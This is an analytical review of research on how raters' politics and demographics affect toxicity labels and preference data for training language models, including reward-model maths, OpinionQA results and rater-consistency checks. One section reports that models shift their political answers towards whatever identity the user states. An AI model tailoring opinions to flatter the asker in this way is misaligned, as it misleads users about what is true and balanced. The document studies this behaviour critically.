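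Respondents removed 60.4% of posts against Black people, 58.6% of those against Jews, 54.8% of those against Palestinians and 54.6% of those against White people. Republicans and Democrats both prioritized removing posts against Black people and Jews over posts against White people, and both became more willing to remove posts as the language grew more severe. Neither group cared about the user's party. Only Democrats were more likely to remove posts against Palestinians than posts against White people, which was the main difference in priorities between the two groups.

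The parties disagreed far more about how much to remove. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove posts or deactivate accounts, whichever group the posts attacked. The gap was widest, at 24.9 points, for removing posts with dehumanising language.

Democrats and Republicans also misjudged which posts the other party would remove. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against Black people and overestimated how often they would remove posts against White people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts against White people and against Jews. These predictions were about a typical member of the other party, but the errors are consistent with the finding that raters struggle to predict how opponents will react to particular comments.

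Two groups can share priorities and still produce different labels. If the party gap for posts against White people were 15 points, in the middle of the usual range, and there were about equal numbers in each party, 62% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans would remove the posts. The majority label would be "remove" among Democrats and "keep" among Republicans, even though both parties give removing posts against White people a lower priority than removing posts against Black people.

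Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray found in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false* that Americans censor material that seems harmful and false to them, which often means their opponents' ideas. This can be consistent with Solomon and colleagues' result, because they changed the user's party but kept the rest of the profile the same, whereas in real posts opponents also express different ideas.

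### Offensive, racist or worth removing

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what they asked raters. A person who thinks a post is bad may still want it left online. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false news headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found them false. Democrats wanted to remove the headline 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Among those who accepted that the headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely to want it removed. The study tested false headlines rather than toxic comments, but a developer who asks "Should this be removed?" may well get a larger political gap than one who asks "Is this toxic?"

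Offensiveness and racism are also different judgments. In Sap and colleagues' first study, the two ratings correlated at 0.80 for anti-Black posts but only 0.41 for African American English and 0.31 for swearing. A single "toxic" label would combine the two ratings and hide that conservatives objected to the swearing without considering it racist.

The survey on removal also gave respondents information that raters don't have, because its profiles stated which group the posts attacked and how severe the language was. A rater who reads "Where is white history month?" has to decide whether it attacks anyone. Republicans and Democrats can agree that platforms should remove dehumanising posts about Black people before mild criticism of White people, and still disagree about which real sentences are dehumanising.

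Conservatives tended to object less than liberals to anti-Black speech, but they objected more to swearing and African American English. The results for anti-Black speech alone are compatible with both parties ranking posts similarly and conservatives requiring something worse before they object. If that were the only difference, a developer could accommodate both parties by moving the cutoff for toxicity. But no single cutoff would reproduce both sets of judgments, because lowering it to flag more swearing for conservatives would also flag more of the racist remarks that they tended to tolerate.

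## Whose opinions preference training reflects in the United States

Developers who train on preference labels usually have to apply one standard to everybody, as does a website that filters toxic comments with a single cutoff. A single reward model gives each answer one score, and if raters prefer different answers, that score depends on how many raters of each kind the developer hired.

### One score for a divided pool

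Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual formula for fitting these scores in 1952. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes how developers apply it to language models. For a prompt with two answers, X and Y, whose rewards are r(X) and r(Y):

probability that a rater prefers X = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of zero means that raters split evenly, and a larger gap means that X wins more often. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. If many raters have judged the same pair and a share p of them preferred X, the best-fitting gap is:

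r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that 60% of the raters belong to a group whose members prefer X with probability 0.9, and the other 40% to a group whose members prefer it with probability 0.2. The share of the whole pool that prefers X is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The table compares the gap for this pool with the gaps for each group alone and for a pool with the group sizes reversed:

| | Share preferring X | Reward gap |
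|---|---|---|
| First group alone | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Second group alone | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Pool with 60% from the first group | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Pool with 40% from the first group | 0.48 | −0.08 |

The pooled gap of 0.49 makes X slightly better than Y, but neither group thinks X is slightly better. If the group sizes were reversed, Y would be the better answer even with everyone's opinions unchanged.

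The gap of 0.49 would be the same if every rater preferred X with probability 0.62. Chua and colleagues point out that standard reward modelling often treats pooled choices as evidence of one shared preference and disagreement as random variation. This assumption is reasonable for two nearly identical summaries, but not for answers about hitting a pet.

The pooled gap also loses most of the information about how consistently a group prefers an answer. If the first group preferred X with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, its gap would more than double, from 2.20 to 4.60, but the gap for the 60% pool would rise only from 0.49 to 0.73.

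The next stage of training can exaggerate a small gap. Developers commonly train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Training that strikes the best balance between the two multiplies the odds of X over Y by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving X 62% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become exp(4.9), or about 134 to 1, and the model gives X more than 99% of the time. With the group sizes reversed and β still at 0.1, it gives X only 31% of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but a weak penalty pushes the model towards giving the majority's answer almost every time.

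### OpinionQA

Companies rarely publish the ratings used to train their commercial models, but researchers can ask a model survey questions and check which people give similar answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. Each poll typically had thousands of American respondents, and the researchers divided them into 60 groups by characteristics such as politics, income and religion. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer.

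To compare two sets of answers, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of respondents by two steps on the answer scale takes twice as much work as moving them by one. Suppose that a question has four ordered answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and that two groups respond like this:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
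|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

To turn the first row into the second, a share of 0.4 has to cross from the first answer to the second, 0.6 from the second to the third, and 0.4 from the third to the fourth. The distance is therefore 1.4. The greatest possible distance is 3, when everyone moves from one end to the other, so the alignment score is:

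1 − 1.4 / 3 = 0.53

Santurkar and colleagues averaged this score over all the questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

The score favours models that spread probability across the answers. A model that gave each of the four answers a probability of 0.25 would score 0.77 with both groups without reflecting any opinion. A model that always answered "a great deal" would score only 0.73 with group 1, although that is the group's most popular answer.

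None of the nine models matched the American population as well as even the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most matched it about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The scores for three OpenAI models show how the match varied between groups. The company trained ada and davinci only on internet text, and text-davinci-003 also on human feedback:

| | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
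|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people in OpenAI's tuned models. The ranking of groups did shift this way, but text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table worse than the untuned davinci did. Its score fell by 0.05 for liberals and by 0.09 for conservatives. The shift was not universal, since AI21's tuned model behaved much like the untuned ones.

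Some of the general fall probably comes from how the score treats confident answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability above 0.99. For example, it assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, while Democrats' own answers varied far more. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared the model with exaggerated versions of each group's views, in which the most popular answer took nearly all the probability. In this comparison, the model closely resembled liberals and moderates. A developer who looked only at the most popular answers would have thought that the model represented Democrats well, when it had lost the disagreement among them. Reward training with a weak penalty could produce this collapse, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

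The high scores for ada, a small and early model, may be the same effect in reverse. If its answers were mostly random, they would be spread out and would best match the groups whose own answers varied most.

Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups by describing the group in the prompt or telling the model to answer as one of its members. They used 500 contentious questions and, for each question, counted only the best result from three prompts, which is a generous test. Every model except ada generally improved, but only modestly. Scores tended to rise by similar amounts for all groups, so the groups that a model had matched poorly still had lower scores than the others.

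Political lean also varied by topic. The model text-davinci-003 was liberal overall but aligned with conservatives on religion. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* describes a similar pattern across 31 models, whose overall partisan preference was small because their extreme views on different topics cancelled out. An average score can therefore make a model look more moderate than it is on individual questions.

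OpinionQA can't show whose preference labels caused these patterns, because Pew's respondents were not the models' raters. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best do resemble the InstructGPT raters in some ways, such as having a college education. But Santurkar and colleagues say they can't infer who rated OpenAI's commercial models, since the company hasn't published that information. Many of the InstructGPT raters were also Southeast Asian, so a model could match American liberals without having learned from them. Few of the InstructGPT raters were over 65, a group that all nine models matched poorly, but preference training can't explain the poor match in the untuned models.

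### Models that adapt to the person asking

The models in OpinionQA are several generations old. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, applied a similar test to six later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depending on the model, answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 57% to 63% of 1,540 Pew questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

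They then took the 500 most partisan questions and changed only what the person asking said about themselves. In one version, the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". The ranges cover the six models:

| Person asking | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

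One sentence moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side on most questions. But describing the user as a university researcher changed each model's figure by no more than five percentage points.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already treat a survey question as coming from a researcher who expects a liberal answer. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time if the prompt didn't describe the questioner, and 87% of the time if it mentioned a progressive Democrat. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses.

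This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from a simpler one, which is that a model might name the answer it favours as the one the user wants. The researcher description would have little effect if the models had already assumed a researcher or if they gave the description no weight. Törnberg and Schimmel also cite as evidence that models with a stronger initial lean to the left moved further right for the Republican, with a correlation of 0.80. But this correlation is based on six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. They also measured the movement from the initial lean, so any random error in the lean would help to create the correlation.

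They nevertheless accept that the lean to the left is real under the usual test conditions. Their experiment shows only that a model doesn't express that position to everybody. The results don't contradict the weak effect of steering in OpinionQA, because the two studies measured different things. A model can move closer to Republicans than to Democrats and still match Republicans badly, for instance by giving the most stereotypically conservative answer every time.

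Preference training could produce such a model because the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula depends on the prompt as well as the answer. If raters write their own prompts and reveal their politics in them, the reward model can learn a gap of 2.20 for prompts from the first group and −1.39 for prompts from the second, instead of averaging the two. Törnberg and Schimmel note that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training on such choices would reward a model for agreeing with whoever is asking. Pooling would then mostly affect people who reveal nothing about themselves.

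### Opinion audits of reward models

Elle tested reward models directly, which avoids some of the problems of inferring opinions from a chatbot's replies. Seven openly available reward models each scored every possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Elle then used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that handles more than two answers to convert the scores into shares, and compared these with the survey groups' answers.

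The reward models best matched the opinions of less-educated people from the American South. They also matched the opinions of people with incomes below $30,000 better than those of many other groups. This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. It was most consistent for income (0.91) and much less so for education (0.42), which makes the finding about education less certain.

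Southerners with little formal education may not have influenced these reward models. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers to a survey question, the shares calculated from those scores will be nearly equal, and they will most closely match the groups whose members disagree most among themselves. The same effect could explain why OpinionQA's untuned models matched poorer people. Reward models also learn mainly from comparisons between complete replies, so their scores for short survey answers may not predict which replies they would reward in training.

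Elle also added descriptions of 180 demographic groups to the prompts, but these seldom improved the match with the intended group, and most models did better without them. The Bradley-Terry argument suggests that adaptation to the user comes from reward models, but these seven don't show it. Newer or commercial reward models may behave differently, or the adaptation may come from another stage of training.

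Elle also tested the models with questions about stereotypes. One described a Christian and a Muslim who fled after a bombing, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The right answer was "unknown" unless the text added that the Christian had confessed. One reward model, Beaver, never chose "unknown" for questions of this kind, while another, Pythia1B, strongly favoured it. So two reward models can rank demographic groups similarly on an opinion survey and still reward very different answers about those groups.

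### Choices that raters never get

Asking Americans to choose between answers gives better evidence on preference labels. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, including a US sample representative by age, gender, race, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or writing help, and picked the best of four answers to each.

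The researchers prepared three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary reply. Most of the prompts varied along one of two dimensions: religion and tradition versus reason and social change, or economic and physical security versus individual autonomy. A choice scored 0 at one end of a dimension, 1 at the other and 0.5 if the answer was balanced. Each person's scores were averages over their choices, excluding any choice of the ordinary reply.

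Americans' scores centred on the middle but spread widely in every direction. When 21 language models wrote their own replies to the same prompts in English, nearly all favoured reason over tradition and autonomy over security. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the models' range covered only 41% of people's scores.

Some of the spread in people's scores is noise. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on each dimension is based on about seven choices. A person who picked randomly among the three prepared answers would typically score 0.15 away from the midpoint. The models' scores are averages over all the prompts, so they should vary less even if the models were equally inconsistent. But random choices would not put all 21 models in the same corner.

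This uniformity affects preference labels because developers usually ask a language model to write the answers that raters compare. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some raters would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, religious raters can only choose the one they dislike least, and the reward model gets no information about their preference for a religious reply, even if the pool of raters is perfectly representative. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four replies in the usual way. Only 15% of the sets contained a reply with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

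Their remedy is to ask one model for four replies "that represent diverse values" at once, so that after writing one reply the model is less likely to write a similar one. The share of sets of four with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. They also trained models on prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset whose raters are demographically balanced. Standard methods did poorly at learning any of the four values from PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, but did much better with replies that one model wrote in this way.

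The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. They balanced the raters by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by politics. At least ten raters judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The American data could therefore help researchers tell whether raters disagree or have no strong preference, which is impossible with only one choice per prompt.

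### Training separate models on each group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether the choice of raters changes a trained model. Of their 1,095 participants, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany, and the results combine both countries. Average ratings didn't differ significantly by country on any scale. Differences between groups could still vary by country, since conservatives and liberals may disagree in different ways in Germany than in the United States.

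The participants rated answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. They did not choose between answers, so their ratings are not preference labels in the usual sense. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter or as a believer in patriarchy.

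Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated the answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, which makes the differences look larger than they are. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer is toxic, the estimate for a comparable man is 45%. If a White participant has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer is emotionally aware, the estimate for a Black participant is 59%. If a liberal has a 50% chance of agreeing, the estimate for a conservative is 56%. Neither politics nor race had a significant effect on toxicity ratings, unlike in Sap and colleagues' first study, where the posts were about race.

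They then trained separate models on each group's ratings by direct preference optimisation, a method that applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. They repeated this with seven base models and combined the results:

| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
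| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Even with equal amounts of data from each group, the choice of group changed the model's behaviour slightly.

It is less clear that the models trained on liberal and White ratings were better. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps they rated more generously, giving high marks to answers that the others would have marked down. But the scores came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. If its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to those of liberals, it will favour the model trained on liberal ratings. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that doesn't show whether conservative or Black raters would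 have agreed.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. The figures show how much toxicity fell relative to a model without this training:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each item | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each item | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating for each item | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

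They conclude that disagreement is useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging did almost as well, and it also leaves one label per item, so the experiment is stronger evidence against majority voting than against single labels. Majority voting also suits these data poorly, since an item with about three raters and five possible ratings may have no majority. The low figure for full agreement may reflect a shortage of data, because raters disagreed about 85% of the time. And a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its raters better.

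### Republicans and Democrats judging the same answers

Other researchers ask people whether a model's answers lean towards one party. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) presents 180,126 such judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote which.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Both groups thought that models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, leaned left more than those of any other company except OpenAI.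 People saw the least slant in Google's models.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Users considered this answer left-leaning. A Google model told to be neutral gave arguments from both sides and noted that the states were divided. People generally found neutral answers less slanted and trusted them more, and perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

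Americans who disagree about the death penalty can still agree that an answer takes a side. How much raters disagree in their preference labels may therefore depend on how the question is worded. Raters asked to choose the answer they agree with will split along party lines more than raters asked to choose the less slanted one. A developer who asked about slant would also be training the model towards a different goal, since an answer can be fair to both sides without reflecting either side's opinion.

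Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Harrison that perceptions of neutrality can conflict with the facts, and that companies may need to put some facts or principles ahead of those perceptions. He also said that large surveys cost too much to repeat regularly, and suggested that companies could survey small groups and train AI models to predict how users would perceive an answer, although such predictions were not yet accurate. Such a model would learn from pooled judgments, much as a reward model does. Because Republicans see a stronger slant to the left than Democrats do, the answers the model scored as neutral would still depend on how many people from each party the company surveyed.

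## How much group membership explains, and how much is error

A developer who balances a pool of raters by party or race assumes that members of a group tend to answer alike. Balancing is also worthwhile only if raters would give the same answers again, which is a separate condition. A woman who has always disliked swearing may rate swear words as offensive every time, while most women of her age and politics don't mind them. Her disagreement with other raters is stable, but her group membership doesn't explain it. A group whose members rushed through the task could also differ from other groups on average without holding a different standard.

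### Dividing the variation among ratings

Statisticians separate these possibilities by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + group + individual + leftover

The item part is how much worse than average people find this text. The group part is how much stricter the rater's group is than other groups, and the individual part is how much stricter this rater is than the rest of the group. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a percentage of it.

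Researchers can measure how much individual raters differ in strictness only if the raters judge the same items or random selections from the same pool. Otherwise, a rater with high scores might be strict or might have received nastier comments. Even with comparable items, the variation left after accounting for each rater's overall strictness contains more than error. A rater may be no stricter than others in general, yet object to an insult about memes because people once mocked him for the same hobby. That reaction reflects his own standard, but because it affects only one comment, researchers can't distinguish it from a mistake unless they ask him to rate the comment again.

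Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated two of these parts for ten datasets. They calculated how much of the variance went with the text and how much with "persona variables", which always included demographics such as age and gender and sometimes included attitudes and habits. For comparison, they did the same for votes in the 2012 US presidential election. These are the figures for five sets of ratings by Americans and for the votes:

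| | Persona variables | Text | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Sentiment of Twitter posts | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

Background and attitudes can therefore predict an answer very well when the question divides the parties. They predict ratings of texts much less well, even in Kumar and colleagues' data, which included variables for attitudes and behaviour.

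The regression probably understates what group membership explains, because it gives each characteristic one effect across all texts. For example, conservatives are lenient about racist remarks but strict about swearing, and these effects partly cancel out. Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline. The percentages also depend on which texts the researchers chose. Sap and colleagues' posts ranged from a complaint about mosquitoes to open racism, so the text explains a large share of the variation in ratings, whereas Kumar and colleagues deliberately picked many borderline comments.

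The leftover column is the hardest to interpret. Hu and Collier left out a term for each rater because adding it barely changed the estimates for persona variables. The leftover therefore combines individual strictness, personal reactions to particular texts, and mistakes. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the leftover is nearly two thirds of the variation, and both perspectivists and defenders of majority voting could cite it as evidence for their view.

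Repeated ratings would distinguish individual standards from error. If people in that survey had rated the same comments twice, and the two sets of ratings had correlated at 0.70, about 70% of the variance would be stable. Texts and persona variables account for 35%, so another 35% would come from individual standards and 30% from error. With a correlation of 0.50, individual standards would account for 15% and error for 50%.

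### Asking the same rater twice

For yes-or-no labels, researchers can use raters' disagreement with themselves to estimate how much of their disagreement with one another is real. Take the figure that Xu and Jurgens cite, that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, and assume that slips are independent and equally common for everyone. Two raters who hold the same view of an item will then give different labels 25% of the time. If they hold opposite views, slips will sometimes make them agree, so they will give different labels 75% of the time. Where d is the share of items on which their views really differ:

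observed disagreement = 0.25 × (1 − d) + 0.75 × d

If the two raters disagree on 40% of items, d is 0.30, meaning they would hold different stable views on 30% of the items and slips would account for the rest of the disagreement. If they disagree on only 25%, there is no evidence that their standards differ. Raters could contradict themselves more or less often on toxicity or safety labels.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should run such checks before they decide how to combine preference labels. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgments.) They draw on public opinion research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with the answers they gave months later. Some respondents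 apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Raters who must choose between two chatbot replies may do the same, although comparing two texts is a more concrete task than answering a question about national policy.

One proposed classification places responses on a spectrum. At one end is the "non-attitude", an answer from somebody with no opinion. Next is the "constructed preference", which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and which may change if something else stands out next time. At the other end is the genuine preference, which stays the same over time and under different wordings. A separate category, the "measurement artifact", covers misread tasks and similar accidents. A developer would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix confusing tasks, and keep genuine disagreement.

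Ghafouri and colleagues propose placing a response on the spectrum by checking whether the rater gives the same answer at another time, under an equivalent wording, and with the options in a different order. They also compare a rater's answers to different items on the same subject. These checks cannot detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

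The simplest check for error is to show raters some items twice and see whether their answers match. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their first answer. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add only $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but gives only a rough estimate of how often other raters contradict themselves. If a rater does so on 25% of yes-or-no items, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about ten percentage points.

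### What the repeated ratings showed

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their checks to two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. The raters came from many countries, but nationality matters less because the checks compare each rater's scores only with that rater's other scores.

The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the pairs with similar prompts. This figure may overstate raters' inconsistency, because many of the pairs probably contained different answers to the same prompt, and a good answer should score higher than a bad one. The researchers closely examined 136 pairs with scores that far apart, and only 65 had the same answer as well as the same prompt.

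They then narrowed these to 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

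These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose only cases with scores at least 15 points apart. The classification is also a matter of judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason to have a preference about them. They would have put the same reversal on a political question in another category.

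The second dataset, PluriHarms, better shows how common such differences are. Its 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and the researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps that large occurred 5% of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24% of the time for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

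In the reactor pair, the average score was also 15 points lower for one prompt than for the other. Independent mistakes would mostly cancel out across some 90 raters, so something must have moved many of them in the same direction. It could have been superficial wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or a real difference in meaning. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a careful rater might think that the prompt about ignoring alarms sounds more like sabotage than the one about maximising power output.

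### The harm labels that changed

The paper's most striking result is that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This would matter a great deal to a developer, since it suggests that unstable answers decide almost one safety label in five. However, the result doesn't rest on repeated ratings. PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied within a theme, such as child harm or privacy:

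inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they would across unrelated prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ enormously in how harmful they are. Here are two imaginary raters' scores for five prompts about children, ranging from a predator's question to a parent's. For both raters, the variance of random sets is 900:

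| | Scores | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 90, 95, 90, 95, 90 | 6 | 0.007 |
| Second rater | 95, 90, 20, 60, 10 | 1,220 | 1.36 |

By this measure the second rater is worse than random, although they may have thought carefully about each prompt and would give the same five scores tomorrow. The first rater looks very reliable but may have reacted only to the mention of children. So a rater with complex views can look inconsistent by this measure.

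Two of the paper's findings fit this explanation. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65, and the half with the lower ratios scored prompts 13 points higher than the other half. This may be because someone who scores nearly every prompt on a dangerous theme above 90 will automatically have both a low ratio and a high average, although Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. The ratio also varied much more between themes (a variance of 0.036 in their statistical model) than between raters (0.008). One would expect this if some themes contain a wider range of prompts, although people may also be less sure of their views on some subjects.

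The flipped labels come from a simulation. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. The label changed for 17 prompts when they drew from the half of the raters with the lowest ratios instead of the whole pool, and for 11 when they drew from the other half. They don't explain how these counts give 18.6%, which would be 17 out of about 91 prompts.

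The filter removes half of the raters, and some labels would change even if the researchers removed half at random, because a few votes decide the outcome on a contested prompt. A comparison with random halves would show how many of the changes are related to inconsistency. A developer who used the filter might get stricter labels because it removes the raters who drew the finest distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

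They also tried to predict the ratio from raters' race, gender, age, education, politics and psychological traits, and found only small effects. If the ratio partly measures carelessness, the careless raters are spread across all the groups, so a developer could not remove them by excluding a particular group.

### Tired or distressed raters

Repeated ratings can also make a temporary reaction look permanent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material or stressful working conditions may change which answers raters prefer. For instance, a strained rater might favour a reply that offers immediate emotional support over a more measured one.

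If raters' moods varied independently around their normal state, the effect would be noise that more ratings would reduce. But people who work for the same contractor may all be under strain at once. If raters choose the emotional reply 50% of the time when rested and 70% when strained, and make half their judgments under strain, that reply wins 60% of the comparisons. Hiring more people under the same conditions would only make the 60% estimate more precise, and the reward model would learn a preference that the raters don't have when rested. Asking the same raters again a week later wouldn't reveal the problem if they were still under strain. A useful test would repeat the same comparisons under different conditions, such as before and after a shift reviewing violent content.

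So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out predictions and a plan for testing them, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets rarely include a rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks, so researchers can't easily test the hypothesis on existing data.

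### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

A real and stable difference between groups may still do little to help predict one person's rating. Suppose that 60% of group A and 50% of group B would call a comment toxic. With 1,000 raters from each group, this difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. But knowing each rater's group would not make guesses about their answers more accurate. Guessing "toxic" for everyone is right 55% of the time. If the group is known, the best guess for members of A is still "toxic", which is right 60% of the time, and either guess for members of B is right 50% of the time, so the average is still 55%.

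The same happens with graded ratings. If two equally large groups differ on average by half a standard deviation, group membership explains only about 6% of the variance, similar to the figures for persona variables. A random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other group 64% of the time. Individual differences cancel out in averages, so the average of 100 members of the stricter group would be stricter than that of 100 members of the other group more than 99.9% of the time. Group differences can therefore change a dataset's labels, as the party differences over removing posts could, even when group membership predicts little about any particular rater.

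The ecological fallacy is inferring a person's behaviour from a group average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information helps a model predict individual raters' ratings. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' dataset. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each rater, which learned from that person's other ratings. They then added a layer for each group, such as women or men, that all its members shared.

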